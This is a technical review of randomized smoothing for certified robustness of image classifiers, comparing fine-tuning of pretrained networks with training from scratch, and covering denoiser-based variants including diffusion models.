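# Fine-Tuning Pretrained Networks for Certified Robustness under Randomized Smoothing, and the Problem of Fair Comparison with Training from Scratch

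## How randomized smoothing certifies a classifier and why it needs noise training

Randomized smoothing gives an image classifier a mathematical guarantee against small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. It runs an ordinary neural network on many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the class that the network outputs most often. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, no change to the image below a certain size can alter the winner. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version of this guarantee that most later work relies on, which is tighter than those of two earlier groups. They used it to certify classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, when no other kind of certified defense worked at that scale. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average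 Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, still described their certification algorithm as the most widely used.

The guarantee has little value unless the network classifies noisy images well, which depends on how it was trained. A researcher can train a network on noisy images from random weights, or adapt one already trained on other data. Many papers report better guarantees from adapting an existing network. How strongly those results support a claim about pretraining itself depends on what else changed, and identifying what could have changed requires knowing how the certificate works.

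### What the guarantee covers

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a classifier mislabel the image. Many defenses have been heuristic, and stronger attacks later broke a number of them. A certificate guarantees that no perturbation up to a stated size will change the classifier's prediction, even one from an attack not yet devised.

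Size here means Euclidean length, written ℓ2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel and color channel. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1.0 is enough to shift one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by 80 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8. A certificate at that radius does not cover even brightening every pixel of a 32 × 32 color image by five levels, which is a change of length 1.09.

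The base classifier f is the ordinary network. The smoothed classifier g returns, for an image x, the class that f most often gives when Gaussian noise is added:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise at each pixel. Write p_A for the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy, and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. The theorem states that g returns the same class for every perturbation shorter than

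R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Practitioners also use this form with more classes, by treating all the probability outside the top class as if it belonged to a single runner-up. This can make the radius smaller but never larger, and the reduction is usually modest because, as Cohen and colleagues observed, most of the remaining probability usually does go to one class.

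The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹ takes that share and returns z, measured in standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.09. Φ⁻¹ gets very steep near 1, so a network that improves from 99 to 99.9 percent correct under noise gains almost as much radius as one that improves from 50 to 80 percent.

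The two-class proof considers a fixed perturbation δ and assumes that only p_A is known about f. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing shows that, among all classifiers with that p_A, one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ loses the most probability when the center of the noise moves from x to x + δ. The winning class then keeps a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Since f could be this worst-case classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A alone. A real network may well be robust beyond this radius, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

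### The CERTIFY procedure

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure, CERTIFY, handles one image at a time:

1. Draw a small sample of noisy copies (100 in their experiments), run f on each, and take the most frequent class as the guess.
2. Draw N fresh noisy copies (100,000 in their experiments) and count how many of them f assigns to the guessed class.
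3. Turn the count into a lower bound on p_A with the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact confidence bound for counts of successes. The bound exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α, which they set to 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the guessed class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because a class chosen for its high count in one sample tends to be overrepresented in that sample. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm because the guessed class then usually gets less than half the votes and the procedure abstains. N is the certification budget and α is the failure probability.

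If σ = 0.5, N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, and a network assigns 99,000 of the noisy copies to the guessed class, the observed share is 0.990, the lower bound is about 0.989, and the radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. If another network assigns only 80,000 copies to that class, the bound is about 0.796 and the radius about 0.41. Both networks would label the image correctly, but the first one's certified radius is nearly three times as large. At around 50,500 copies, the bound falls to one half and the procedure abstains. Even if all 100,000 copies go to the guessed class, the radius is only about 3.8σ according to Sun and colleagues, or 1.9 here.

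Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. Abstentions count as failures. Sampling makes the measured figure approximate, but Cohen and colleagues found that its curve almost coincided with that of a proper statistical lower bound. Because R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), an image counts if the correct class has a p_A, or in practice a lower bound on it, of at least Φ(r/σ). At σ = 0.5, this threshold is 84 percent for a radius of 0.5 and 98 percent for a radius of 1.0. Some papers instead report the average certified radius, which summarizes certified accuracy across all radii in one number.

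Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images in ten classes, show the effect of the noise level. They certified each network with the same level of noise they had used to train it.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

More noise increases every radius but makes the images harder to classify. The top row contains zeros because the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level is 3.8 × 0.25 = 0.95. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore means little without both the radius and the noise level.

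### Why a network trained on clean images fails

The theorem holds regardless of how f was trained, whether f has random weights, was trained on noisy images, or was trained on a billion photographs from the web. Two networks with the same vote counts on an image receive the same radius. At fixed certification settings, pretraining can help only by making the network more accurate on noisy copies of the test images. Better features or higher accuracy on clean photographs matter only to the extent that they improve accuracy on those noisy copies.

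A classifier trained only on natural images performs poorly on the noisy images used in randomized smoothing. In a space with thousands of dimensions, Gaussian noise puts almost no probability near its center. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28, while certified radii are around 1. Noisy and natural images therefore form two practically separate populations, and the classifier's predictions on noisy images may be close to arbitrary because it was never trained on them.

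Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, measured the damage. Their own method puts a denoiser in front of a pretrained network, and as a baseline they smoothed ordinary clean-trained networks without one. At radius 0.5 these certified 4 percent of ImageNet test images and 3 percent on CIFAR-10, where networks of the same architecture trained on noisy images certified 52 and 45 percent. At radius 1.0 the clean-trained networks certified nothing on either dataset. Smoothing had already ruined their accuracy on unperturbed images, which fell to 12 percent on ImageNet and 9 percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10. (For the noise-trained networks, the original paper by Cohen and colleagues gives 49 and 43 percent at this radius. Even the standard baseline shifts by two or three points from one paper to the next.)

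In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern on four datasets, including handwritten digits and German traffic signs. They raised the smoothing noise for pairs of smoothed networks with the same architecture, one trained with noise and one without. Accuracy collapsed in both, but at a lower noise level in the network trained without noise. They measured robustness by accuracy under a strong attack, so the result supports the general point about noise but gives no certified figures.

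### Noise augmentation

The usual remedy is noise augmentation, which means adding fresh Gaussian noise to the training images. Sun and colleagues write the objective as follows, with θ for the network's weights and L for the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class:

minimize over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of (1/m) · Σᵢ L(f_θ(x + δᵢ), y), where δ₁, …, δₘ ~ N(0, σ²I).

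To justify this loss, Cohen and colleagues start from the ideal objective, which is to maximize the logarithm of the probability that f classifies a noisy copy correctly. Hard class decisions give no useful gradient, so they replace each decision with the network's softmax probability. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so lowering the noisy cross-entropy raises a lower bound on this approximate objective. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) contrasts the smoothed classifier's risk, which applies the loss to the average prediction, with the noise-augmentation risk, which averages the losses on individual noisy copies.

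Noise augmentation therefore optimizes certified accuracy only indirectly. The loss includes neither a radius nor the threshold Φ(r/σ), and Cohen and colleagues suspected that a method aimed at certified accuracy would do better. A network trained from random weights with this loss is a convenient baseline for comparison with fine-tuning, but it may not be the best that training from scratch can achieve.

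Cohen and colleagues fixed the smoothing noise at σ = 0.50 and varied the training noise. Certified accuracy fell whenever the two differed, and it seemed to fall further when the training noise was too low than when it was too high. A network pretrained on clean images is the extreme case of too little noise, since its training noise is zero. It needs either fine-tuning on noisy images or a separate step that removes the noise before the network classifies the image.

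Matching the two levels is still a convention. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that noise augmentation does not help for every kind of data. Their proof covers two classes and assumes that training finds the best possible classifier for the training distribution. The effect of noise training depends on how far apart the regions belonging to one class lie. If they are far apart, noise training shrinks each region, smoothing shrinks it again, and the smoothed classifier makes more errors than it would after clean training. Noise training can reduce errors when the regions are close together. The theorems concern accuracy on unperturbed images, which sets an upper limit on certified accuracy but does not determine it. Pal and Sulam's experiments suggest that real image data fall into the case where noise training can help, which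 is consistent with the collapse of clean-trained networks described above.

They also report better results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when training noise and smoothing noise may differ, which seems to conflict with the experiment by Cohen and colleagues. That experiment covered only one smoothing level, so I don't expect it to settle the matter for other datasets or networks, especially pretrained ones. Matched noise is a sensible default, but a study that tunes the training noise for one network and leaves the other at the default gives the first an advantage.

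### From scratch, or from a pretrained network

Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses only the target dataset. Pretraining means training first on another dataset or task, usually a larger one, and fine-tuning means continuing from those weights on the target dataset. Any of these may use clean or noisy images, and fine-tuning may update every weight or only a few.

Suppose someone fine-tunes an ImageNet-pretrained network on noisy CIFAR-10 images, and it certifies more test images at radius 0.5 than a network trained from scratch. If the certification settings were the same, the theorem implies that the fine-tuned network gave the correct class often enough under noise to clear the threshold on more of the test images. The theorem does not explain which difference between the networks or their training caused this. The pretrained weights could be responsible, but the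 fine-tuned network may also be larger, may have trained on more images or for more steps, or may have been compared with a less carefully tuned baseline.

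## Experiments that change the starting weights and train on noisy images

Testing whether the starting weights are responsible requires training the same network twice on the same noisy images, once from random weights and once from pretrained weights, with nothing else changed. Several groups have run experiments close to this one, in which the noisy images go directly into the classifier without a denoiser. The main obstacle is that pretraining usually changes more than the starting weights, and it may or may not include noise.

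### ImageNet pretraining with adversarial noise training

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, made an early comparison of this kind, a year before *Denoised Smoothing*. Their main subject was a training method, SmoothAdv, which moves each training image to a harder position before adding noise. For an image x with label y, it searches within distance ε of x for the point x̂ that maximizes

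−log E[F(x̂ + δ)_y], where δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

and F(·)_y is the base network's softmax probability for the correct class. They estimated the average from one to eight noisy copies, took a few gradient steps to find x̂, and trained the network on noisy copies of x̂. With ε = 0 the method reduces to noise augmentation.

For the pretraining experiment, they shrank ImageNet images to 32 × 32 pixels and used SmoothAdv to train a 110-layer residual network (ResNet-110) on them for 150 epochs (passes through the dataset). They then replaced the 1,000-class output layer with a new 10-class layer and trained all the weights on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. The from-scratch networks had the same architecture and trained on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs. In a separate experiment without pretraining, they used an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier to label 500,000 unlabeled images and added these to CIFAR-10.

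These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent, with the best network chosen separately at each radius:

| Radius | Noise augmentation (Cohen and colleagues) | SmoothAdv from scratch | SmoothAdv with pretraining | Gain from pretraining | SmoothAdv with unlabeled images | SmoothAdv with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 73 | 80 | +7 | 80 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 58 | 62 | +4 | 63 | 63 |
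| 0.75 | 32 | 48 | 52 | +4 | 52 | 52 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 38 | 38 | 0 | 40 | 37 |
| 1.25 | 17 | 33 | 34 | +1 | 34 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 29 | 30 | +1 | 29 | 29 |
| 1.75 | 10 | 24 | 25 | +1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2.0 | 7 | 18 | 19 | +1 | 19 | 18 |
| 2.25 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 17 | 16 |

Pretraining clearly helped up to radius 0.75. Beyond that, the gain never exceeded one percentage point, which is too small to interpret because each figure comes from the best of many networks and, with 10,000 test images, has a standard error of up to half a point. Changing the training method mattered more. Without pretraining, SmoothAdv's certified accuracy was 11 to 16 points higher than that of noise augmentation at every radius.

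The search for good settings favored training from scratch. The from-scratch grid covered 640 combinations of settings and two attack algorithms, PGD (projected gradient descent) and DDN (decoupled direction and norm). For the pretrained networks, Salman and colleagues used 320 combinations and only PGD. In their detailed results for attacks of two to six steps with one noisy copy, the best from-scratch network certified 35 percent with DDN and 30 percent with PGD at radius 1.0, and 16 percent with DDN and 10 percent with PGD at radius 2.25. Pretraining might therefore have shown a gain at these large radii if the pretrained networks had also been trained with DDN.

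The pretrained networks had an advantage in data and computation. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, so one pretraining run processed about 26 times as many images as a from-scratch run. The study includes no from-scratch network trained long enough to match this. It also includes no network pretrained on clean ImageNet images, so the gain could come from general visual features or from earlier training on noisy images.

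Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, tried pretraining with a different certificate, which uses uniform noise and covers perturbations measured by ℓ1 length, the sum of the absolute changes. If the noise at each pixel value lies between −λ and λ, the certified radius is λ(2p_A − 1). This radius grows linearly with p_A, while the Gaussian radius rises steeply as p_A nears 1, so these radii are not comparable with the Euclidean ones.

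They combined pretraining with stability training, which penalizes a network when noise changes its output. The CIFAR-10 results, again in percent, were:

| ℓ1 radius | Noise augmentation | Stability training | Stability training with pretraining | Gain from pretraining | Stability training with unlabeled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 70 | 74 | +4 | 74 |
| 1.0 | 59 | 60 | 62 | +2 | 63 |
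| 1.5 | 51 | 53 | 55 | +2 | 54 |
| 2.0 | 43 | 47 | 48 | +1 | 48 |
| 2.5 | 33 | 43 | 43 | 0 | 43 |
| 3.0 | 27 | 39 | 40 | +1 | 38 |
| 3.5 | 22 | 35 | 37 | +2 | 34 |
| 4.0 | 18 | 28 | 33 | +5 | 31 |

Here the gain was largest at both ends of the range, for no obvious reason. As with SmoothAdv, the training loss made a bigger difference than pretraining over much of the range, up to 13 points at radius 3.5. Yang and colleagues list no pretrained network without stability training, so their results don't show whether pretraining would help as much with plain noise augmentation.

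### Noise in pretraining and noise in fine-tuning

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing*, varied the noise in pretraining and fine-tuning separately. They pretrained on ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels in three ways: on clean images, on images with noise of σ = 0.25, and on a mixture, with each image's noise level drawn at random from a set that included zero. They then fine-tuned either the full network or only a new output layer on clean or noisy CIFAR-10 images.

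For each combination, the table gives the base network's accuracy on clean images without smoothing, followed by certified accuracy at radius 0.25, both as percentages.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Full network | Frozen features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 97.8 / 10.1 | 94.3 / 10.1 |
| Clean | σ = 0.25 | 77.6 / 69.4 | 23.8 / 16.5 |
| σ = 0.25 | Clean | 94.4 / 21.6 | 84.8 / 65.9 |
| σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.25 | 83.1 / 72.6 | 77.9 / 72.6 |
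| Mixed | Clean, one epoch | 96.6 / 65.9 | 94.7 / 65.3 |
| Mixed | Clean | 98.0 / 71.4 | 96.0 / 67.3 |

When the whole network was fine-tuned on noisy CIFAR-10 images, adding noise to pretraining raised certified accuracy only from 69.4 to 72.6 percent. With frozen features, the same change raised it from 16.5 to 72.6 percent. Features learned from clean images evidently work poorly on noisy ones, and training a new output layer cannot correct this, but fine-tuning the whole network can correct most of it.

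Fine-tuning on clean images can instead make the network lose robustness it already had. After pretraining at a single noise level, certified accuracy was 21.6 percent when all the weights were fine-tuned on clean images and 65.9 percent when the features were frozen. Mixed-noise pretraining avoided most of this loss even when every weight could change. The mixed-noise network reached 65.9 percent after a single epoch of fine-tuning and 71.4 percent at best, without training on any noisy CIFAR-10 images.

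Qiu and colleagues attribute this to a distribution gap between the pretraining and fine-tuning images. If pretraining covered the noise levels used in fine-tuning, the network needs only small adjustments for the new dataset and keeps its robustness. Without that overlap, it has to change more and loses what it learned in pretraining. Mixed-noise pretraining includes clean images, so fine-tuning on clean images is not a large shift.

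The explanation fits the clean fine-tuning results well. It is less informative about noisy fine-tuning, because clean pretraining followed by noisy fine-tuning also has no overlap in noise levels and still came within 3.2 points of noisy pretraining. That network had no robustness to forget, and fine-tuning trained it on the noise that the certificate requires. Qiu and colleagues illustrate the gap with a diagram but do not measure it or how far the weights moved, so I would treat the explanation as a plausible account of forgetting.

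### Normalization statistics

The mixed-noise result also depends on how the network normalizes its internal features. Batch normalization rescales a feature value x to

γ(x − E)/√V + β,

where E and V are the mean and variance of that feature over a batch of images, and γ and β are learned. In mixed-noise pretraining each batch contains clean and noisy images. In clean fine-tuning it contains only clean ones, so the same clean image gets different normalized features in the two stages. Layer, group and instance normalization compute E and V within each image and do not have this problem.

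Qiu and colleagues compared four types of normalization layer, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. After mixed-noise pretraining and clean fine-tuning, all four versions classified about 98 percent of clean images correctly. At radius 0.25, however, the version with batch normalization certified only 12.3 percent of images, compared with 66.3 percent for instance normalization and 71.4 percent each for group and layer normalization. Qiu and colleagues used layer normalization for their other experiments.

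They attribute the failure to the shift in statistics, which forces the network to make large changes during fine-tuning. There may also be a simpler cause. At test time, batch normalization normally uses averages stored during training. Here those averages come from clean images, but certification feeds the network only noisy ones. Recomputing the averages on noisy images before certifying would show how much robustness the network had actually lost, but the main text doesn't include this test.

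The experiment's warning about batch normalization applies to fine-tuning on clean images. It does not show that batch normalization is harmful when fine-tuning uses noisy images, because the stored averages then come from noisy images too. Earlier work recommended freezing the features to transfer robustness, but with layer normalization and mixed-noise pretraining, Qiu and colleagues did better by updating the full network.

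### The from-scratch networks in the same study

Qiu and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. Their default was a ResNet-152 with layer normalization, trained for 100 epochs, and the main text doesn't indicate a different choice for these networks. They compared them with a network pretrained on mixed noise and fine-tuned for one epoch on clean images. The pretrained network's certified accuracy was 66.7 percent at radius 0.25, against 59.3 percent for the best from-scratch network, and 45.0 against 41.7 percent at radius 0.5. At larger radii its accuracy was lower, at 27.2 against 29.6 percent at radius 0.75 and 16.9 against 20.8 percent at radius 1.0. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 8.3 points higher at radius 0.25 and one point lower at radius 1.0.

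That comparison changes the starting weights, the noise in fine-tuning and the length of fine-tuning together. A closer match comes from combining it with another of their experiments, in which they used the same noise level for both pretraining and fine-tuning:

| Training noise σ | Radius 0.25, scratch | Radius 0.25, pretrained | Radius 0.75, scratch | Radius 0.75, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
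| 0.25 | 59.3% | 78.6% | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| 0.50 | 49.0% | 62.3% | 29.6% | 36.1% |
| 1.00 | 39.1% | 42.1% | 24.8% | 27.4% |

Pretraining did better than training from scratch in every row. At radius 0.25, its advantage fell from 19 points to 3 as the noise increased. One possible reason is that heavy noise hides the fine detail that a network learns to use on ImageNet, though none of the experiments tests this.

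The size of these gains is hard to trust, partly because the from-scratch networks look weak. The from-scratch network reached only 87.5 percent accuracy when trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, while residual networks commonly exceed 93 percent. With noise of σ = 0.25, its certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 59.3 percent, slightly below the 60 percent that Salman and colleagues list for Cohen and colleagues' smaller ResNet-110 at the same noise level. A large network with layer normalization may need different settings when it starts from random weights, and Qiu and colleagues tried only three learning rates for each model.

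The other difficulty is that some of the paper's results are inconsistent. Pretraining and fine-tuning at σ = 0.25 gives 72.6 percent at radius 0.25 in the grid but 78.6 percent in the comparison of noise levels, and the main text does not explain the difference. The two set-ups appear identical, yet the six-point gap between them is nearly twice the 3.2-point gap between clean and noisy pretraining in the grid.

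For their headline result, they report that one model reached 98.0 percent clean accuracy and 80.1 percent certified accuracy at radius 0.25. The 98.0 percent is the accuracy of the base network without added noise, which has no certificate. The smoothed classifier, which has a certificate, scored 90.2 percent at radius 0. They describe the 80.1 percent as 5.2 points above the previous best, SmoothAdv's 74.9 percent, but Salman and colleagues had already reported 80 percent with pretraining and 81 percent with pretraining and unlabeled images.

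### Pretraining by reconstruction

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification*, built noise into a pretraining task that needs no labels. Their method, DMAE, adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to an image, divides it into patches and hides three quarters of them. An encoder processes the visible noisy patches, and a decoder then predicts the clean image. The loss is the mean squared error over all patches, so the network must denoise the visible patches as well as fill in the missing ones. After pretraining, the researchers discarded the decoder, added a linear output layer to the encoder and fine-tuned all the weights on noisy labeled images.

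To see whether the noise helped, they compared DMAE with a masked autoencoder (MAE), which performs a similar reconstruction task without noise. Both encoders were ViT-Base vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They froze each encoder and trained only a linear layer on top (linear probing). On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the DMAE encoder certified 45.3 percent of images at radius 0.5, compared with 13.3 percent for the MAE encoder. At σ = 1.0, four times the noise level of its pretraining, DMAE still did better but certified only 5.4 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for MAE.

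This matches the pattern in Qiu and colleagues' frozen-feature experiment, which used a different architecture and pretraining task. The two encoders are not perfectly matched, because Wu and colleagues took the MAE weights from another group's release instead of training both encoders under one recipe. More importantly, they did not fine-tune the full MAE encoder on noisy images. Full fine-tuning raised the DMAE encoder from 45.3 to 69.6 percent at the same radius and noise level, and it might also have closed much of the gap for the MAE encoder, which was pretrained on clean images.

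Lengthening pretraining from 700 to 1,100 epochs before identical fine-tuning had a small effect, changing certified accuracy by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. The fine-tuning loss could matter more. With the larger ViT-Large encoder, adding a penalty for disagreement between predictions on different noisy copies of an image improved certified accuracy over plain cross-entropy on noisy images by 1.0 point at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, and by 7.9 points at σ = 0.5 and radius 1.5.

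Wu and colleagues also transferred the ViT-Base encoder to CIFAR-10. An extra 50 epochs of DMAE pretraining on CIFAR-10 images, before fine-tuning, raised certified accuracy by 1.6 to 2.5 points at four radii from 0.25 to 1.0, to 80.8, 67.1, 49.7 and 37.7 percent. The pretrained ResNet-110 networks from 2019 had certified 80, 62, 52 and 38 percent with the same certification budget and failure probability. Those networks had 1.7 million parameters each, while the transformer had 87 million. Noise-aware pretraining of a much larger network therefore clearly improved certified accuracy only at radius 0.5, although the older figures come from a wide search with a stronger training loss.

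The main text of the DMAE paper includes no vision transformer trained from random weights on noisy images. Its from-scratch baselines come from earlier papers, most of which used much smaller residual networks. A from-scratch transformer would have been especially useful on ImageNet, where DMAE uses the same 1.28 million images for pretraining and fine-tuning. With a comparable amount of training, it would have shown what the pretrained weights contribute when pretraining adds no new images.

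*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) combines denoising with contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar representations for different versions of the same image.

### Separating the start from noise and extra data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) also used contrastive pretraining in *Sparse Transfer Learning Accelerates and Enhances Certified Robustness*, but they included networks trained from scratch. Their main aim was to reduce the computation needed for certification by updating only a few parameters. For comparison, they trained a ResNet-50 directly on each task and fine-tuned all the weights of a pretrained one. For CIFAR-10, they pretrained with contrastive learning and Center Smoothing, a form of randomized smoothing for networks that output vectors instead of classes. They appear to have used CIFAR-10 images for pretraining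 too, so the pretrained network started from different weights and had more training in total, but no new images.

At radius 0.25 on CIFAR-10, direct training certified 60.4 percent of images and full fine-tuning certified 61.2 percent. Sampling error could explain this difference, even with all 10,000 test images.

Li and colleagues found larger gains on CelebV-HQ, a collection of face videos with labels for 83 attributes. They pretrained on 40 attributes and fine-tuned separately on each of the others. Pretraining raised average certified accuracy from 55.8 to 59.1 percent, and from 39.2 to 54.2 percent when they kept only 1 percent of the data for the later tasks. The directly trained network then had very few images, while the pretrained one had also learned from much more data and 40 sets of labels. The 15-point gain is good evidence that pretraining helps when labeled data are scarce,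 but it does not show that pretrained weights are a better start when both networks have the same data.

The 2019 and 2020 experiments with unlabeled images suggest the same conclusion. Salman and colleagues gained 7 points at radius 0.25 from pretraining and 7 from unlabeled images, but only 8 from both together. Yang and colleagues also found similar gains from the two methods at most radii. If pretrained weights had a separate advantage, we might expect a larger gain from combining the two. The gains would overlap if both methods worked mainly by exposing the network to more images. But a small ResNet-110 may also have had little capacity left to improve, so the overlap does not settle whether pretrained weights have a separate advantage.

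The evidence on noise in pretraining is clearer. Pretraining with noise helps a lot when the features stay frozen or when fine-tuning uses only clean images. When the whole network trains on noisy images, which is the usual procedure, the only evidence is the 3.2-point difference in Qiu and colleagues' grid, which is smaller than the unexplained variation in their results.

The closest available comparison for the effect of the starting weights also comes from their study. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.25, the from-scratch network certified 59.3 percent, and a network pretrained on clean ImageNet images certified 69.4 percent after noisy fine-tuning. Because the pretraining images were clean, noise seen during pretraining cannot explain the 10-point difference. The extra 1.28 million images, the additional training or the weak baseline could. Li and colleagues gained 0.8 points without new images,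 which suggests that the data matter a good deal, but they used a different network and pretraining task, so subtracting their gain from the 10 points would not isolate the effect of the data.

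## Experiments that fine-tune a classifier behind a denoiser

The networks in the previous section received noisy images directly. Another approach removes most of the noise first, so the classifier sees images close to the clean ones it was trained on. An off-the-shelf pretrained classifier can then work without further training, but fine-tuning it on denoised images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by roughly 3 to 20 percentage points, depending on the study and the radius.

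### Denoised smoothing

In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman and colleagues built the base classifier from two networks:

f(x + δ) = f_clf(D(x + δ)), where δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

The smoothing certificate applies to a denoiser D followed by a pretrained classifier f_clf without a new proof, because the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier f. The noise enters before the denoiser, so D and f_clf together count as one such f, and the radius from CERTIFY applies to the original image.

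The guarantee therefore applies to the denoiser and classifier together, not to the pretrained classifier alone. A bad denoiser lowers p_A and shrinks the radius, but the certificate stays valid. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise, not the attacker's perturbation.

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level and compared two losses. The usual one is the mean squared error between the denoised image D(x + δ) and the clean image x. Their alternative, the stability loss, is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on the denoised image and the label it gives the clean image. Denoisers trained with the stability loss left strange artifacts in the images but produced better certificates, since the classifier only has to label the denoised image correctly.

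Salman and colleagues certified 41 percent of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 and 19 percent at radius 1.0 by placing their best denoisers in front of a frozen ResNet-110. Noise-trained networks of the same architecture certified 45 and 21 percent. The gap was much larger on ImageNet, where a frozen ResNet-50 with a denoiser certified 33 and 14 percent and noise-trained ones certified 52 and 39 percent. Salman and colleagues regarded noise training as an upper limit for their method, because noise training can adjust the whole classifier. They chose not to fine-tune the classifier, although an earlier group had fine-tuned one behind a denoising autoencoder.

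### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually. To train one, researchers take a clean image x, choose a time step t and form

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε, where ε ~ N(0, I).

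The constant α_t falls as t increases, so later steps contain more noise. The network learns to predict ε from x_t, which amounts to estimating the clean image.

Smoothing supplies x + σε, which has a different scale. Multiplying it by √α_t gives √α_t · x + √α_t · σε, and this has the same distribution as x_t when the two noise variances agree:

σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t.

For a given σ, one finds the time step that satisfies this equation, rescales the noisy image and passes it to the diffusion model. These models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles all distances relative to the 0-to-1 scale. A σ of 0.5 therefore becomes 1.0, and the matching time step has α_t = 0.5. Carlini and colleagues halve the resulting radius to convert it back.

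A single diffusion model can denoise images at every noise level, and training on many levels appears to make it better at each. Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and measured how accurately a frozen vision transformer (ViT) classified the denoised images. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1 percent when the diffusion model had trained only on that noise level, 68.1 percent when it had trained on three levels, and 72.3 percent after standard training on the full range.

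When generating an image, a diffusion model runs hundreds of steps. Each step estimates the clean image, mixes that estimate with the current noisy image and adds a little fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues stop after the first estimate. The noisy input contains all the available information about x, and fresh noise can only destroy some of it. The full process produces sharper images but adds detail that may belong to another class, whereas the single estimate is blurry and mostly faithful. Stopping early also takes far less computation, which matters when certifying one image takes up to 100,000 noisy copies.

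The accuracy argument applies to samplers that add random noise. With a deterministic 18-step sampler, accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.0 rose from 35.8 to 53.8 percent for a Wide-ResNet and from 50.8 to 54.0 percent for a ViT. This sampler evaluates the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy, and Carlini and colleagues report no certified accuracy for it.

Their single-step version certified 71.1 percent of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 without fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images, more than twice the 33 percent from the custom denoiser. It also replaced the ResNet-50 classifier with BEiT-large, a transformer with 305 million parameters, so the better denoiser accounts for only part of the improvement.

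### The error that the denoiser leaves behind

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, wrote out what the classifier actually receives. If ε̂ is the noise that the diffusion model predicts, the single-step estimate of the clean image is

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t.

Substituting the definition of x_t gives

x̂ = x + √((1 − α_t) / α_t) · (ε − ε̂).

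At the matched time step, the factor multiplying the prediction error ε − ε̂ equals the noise level σ, so on the 0-to-1 scale the denoised image is x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂). Without a denoiser, the classifier would see x + σε. The denoiser replaces the noise ε with a smaller but nonzero prediction error, which is still multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, Hedayatnia and colleagues found that both the Euclidean and perceptual distances between clean and denoised images grew steadily with the noise level.

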